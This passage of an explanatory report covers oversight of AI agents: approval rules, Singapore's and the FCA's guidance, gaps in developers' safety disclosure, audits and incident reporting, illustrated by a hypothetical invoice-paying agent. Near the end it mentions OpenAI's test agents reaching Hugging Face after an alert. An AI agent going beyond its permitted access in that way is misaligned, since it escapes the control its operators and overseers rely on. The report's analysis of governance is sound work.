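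The agencies also leave each organisation to decide which actions count as low risk. They suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but set no thresholds. They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. An agent may still stop and ask for help when it is uncertain, so it can add to the approvals its designers require but not remove any.

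### Singapore and the UK

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is also voluntary but less restrictive about giving agents consequential work. It advises companies to limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, make particular people accountable for it, require approval for important steps such as irreversible actions, and tell users what the agent can do. Under this framework, a manufacturer could let the invoice agent make payments within set limits, which the six agencies' low-risk rule would probably exclude.

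The FCA relies on rules that already apply to the firms it regulates. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from supervision, testing programmes and talks with industry. It includes 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Firms are responsible for the AI they buy as well as the AI they build.

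National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes several poor practices that would make an audit harder. Some firms deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for raising them, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. Some accepted vendors' assurances without testing them.

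The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and can control the risks in real time. If a firm breaks existing rules, the FCA can fine it, ban individuals from regulated work or prosecute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. A firm that repeated the poor examples from October might break a rule, although the examples are not rules themselves.

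The manufacturer is not a financial firm, so the FCA's expectations would affect it mainly through its bank. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent is allowed to do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. The bank might reasonably refuse the invoice agent's orders unless the manufacturer had signed a mandate for them.

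The software company that supplies the agent could also come under the FCA's authority. The FCA has warned that a business may need authorisation to provide payment services even if it calls itself a technology provider. An update that lets the agent send payments, rather than only draft them for a person to send, might bring the supplier under these rules. The manufacturer should therefore ask its supplier about authorisation whenever an update gives the agent new powers.

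### What developers disclose

Before buying an agent, the manufacturer would want to know how its developer had tested it, but public documents often lack this information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which also examined whether agents identify themselves, covers 30 agents. The researchers selected agents that were autonomous, publicly or commercially important, available, and usable for a range of tasks. They recorded 45 items of information about each one, including details of its design, approval settings and safety testing, and invited the developers to comment.

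| What the researchers found | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| No information about testing by third parties | 23 of 30 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 of 30 |

Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Evaluating the underlying model is not enough, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has access to a bank account.

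These figures measure only what developers disclosed, so they may understate the safeguards in place. A developer might test its agent thoroughly but keep the results private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, or show them only to large customers. Companies that sell agents to other businesses may leave the monitoring to those customers. The figures could also overstate safeguards, since a published evaluation may describe an older version of the product or a test that left out its riskiest tools.

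A lack of disclosure still matters to the manufacturer, which cannot rely on a test it has not seen. It could ask for the results and require them in the contract, but the FCA's examples suggest that even regulated financial firms sometimes fail to check what vendors tell them. A small customer may also have too little bargaining power to insist.

The Index describes the situation at the end of 2025. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed measurements of monitoring and prompt injection for newer models. Both were already among the few developers that published evaluations of their agents, so these reports are not evidence that other developers have become more open.

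### What outside audits and incident reports add

An outside auditor could check whether undisclosed safeguards exist and work. In the invoice example, an auditor could run a test payment through the agent, compare the log with the bank statement, and notice that the log did not save the register's replies. The manufacturer could then fix the logging before the Hartley error.

The AI Act does not usually require such an audit. For most uses in Annex III, providers will assess their own systems before putting them on the market. This is cheaper and avoids a wait for scarce auditors, but it means the company that designed the log also decides whether it is good enough.

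Auditors can examine only what a developer lets them see, and even specialist evaluators have had only partial access to models' reasoning. Audit results can also become outdated when the developer changes the model or the customer connects a new tool. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, the FCA believes agents need continuous assurance, which a single inspection before launch would not provide.

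Incident reporting covers problems that audits miss. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must normally report to the authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

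These deadlines would have made a limited difference to the Medicare breach. A 15-day deadline starts only when someone notices the incident, so it could have shortened the 30 days OpenAI took to tell Services Australia, but not the 54 days it took to discover the breach. The report would also have gone to a regulator, who would have had to pass it on to Services Australia. California's definition mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so a break-in at a statistics website might not qualify.

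The FCA plans to go further for the firms it regulates, which already have to report major incidents. According to Legal 500, it will also expect them to report serious AI failures and near-misses. Near-misses can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. OpenAI is not subject to the FCA's reporting rules, but it received an alert two weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face. If it had been required to report that alert to an outside body, someone there might have asked why the tests were continuing.

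The regulator will have to define near-misses carefully. If firms reported every action that a monitor flagged, false alarms would bury the important reports. One workable definition for the invoice agent would be a payment that the agent decided to send but a check stopped.

Reports from many companies could also reveal a cause that none of them could identify alone. If ten manufacturers each reported a misdirected payment, a regulator might notice that all ten agents used the same currency converter. Each company would first need a log of the tools its agent had called.
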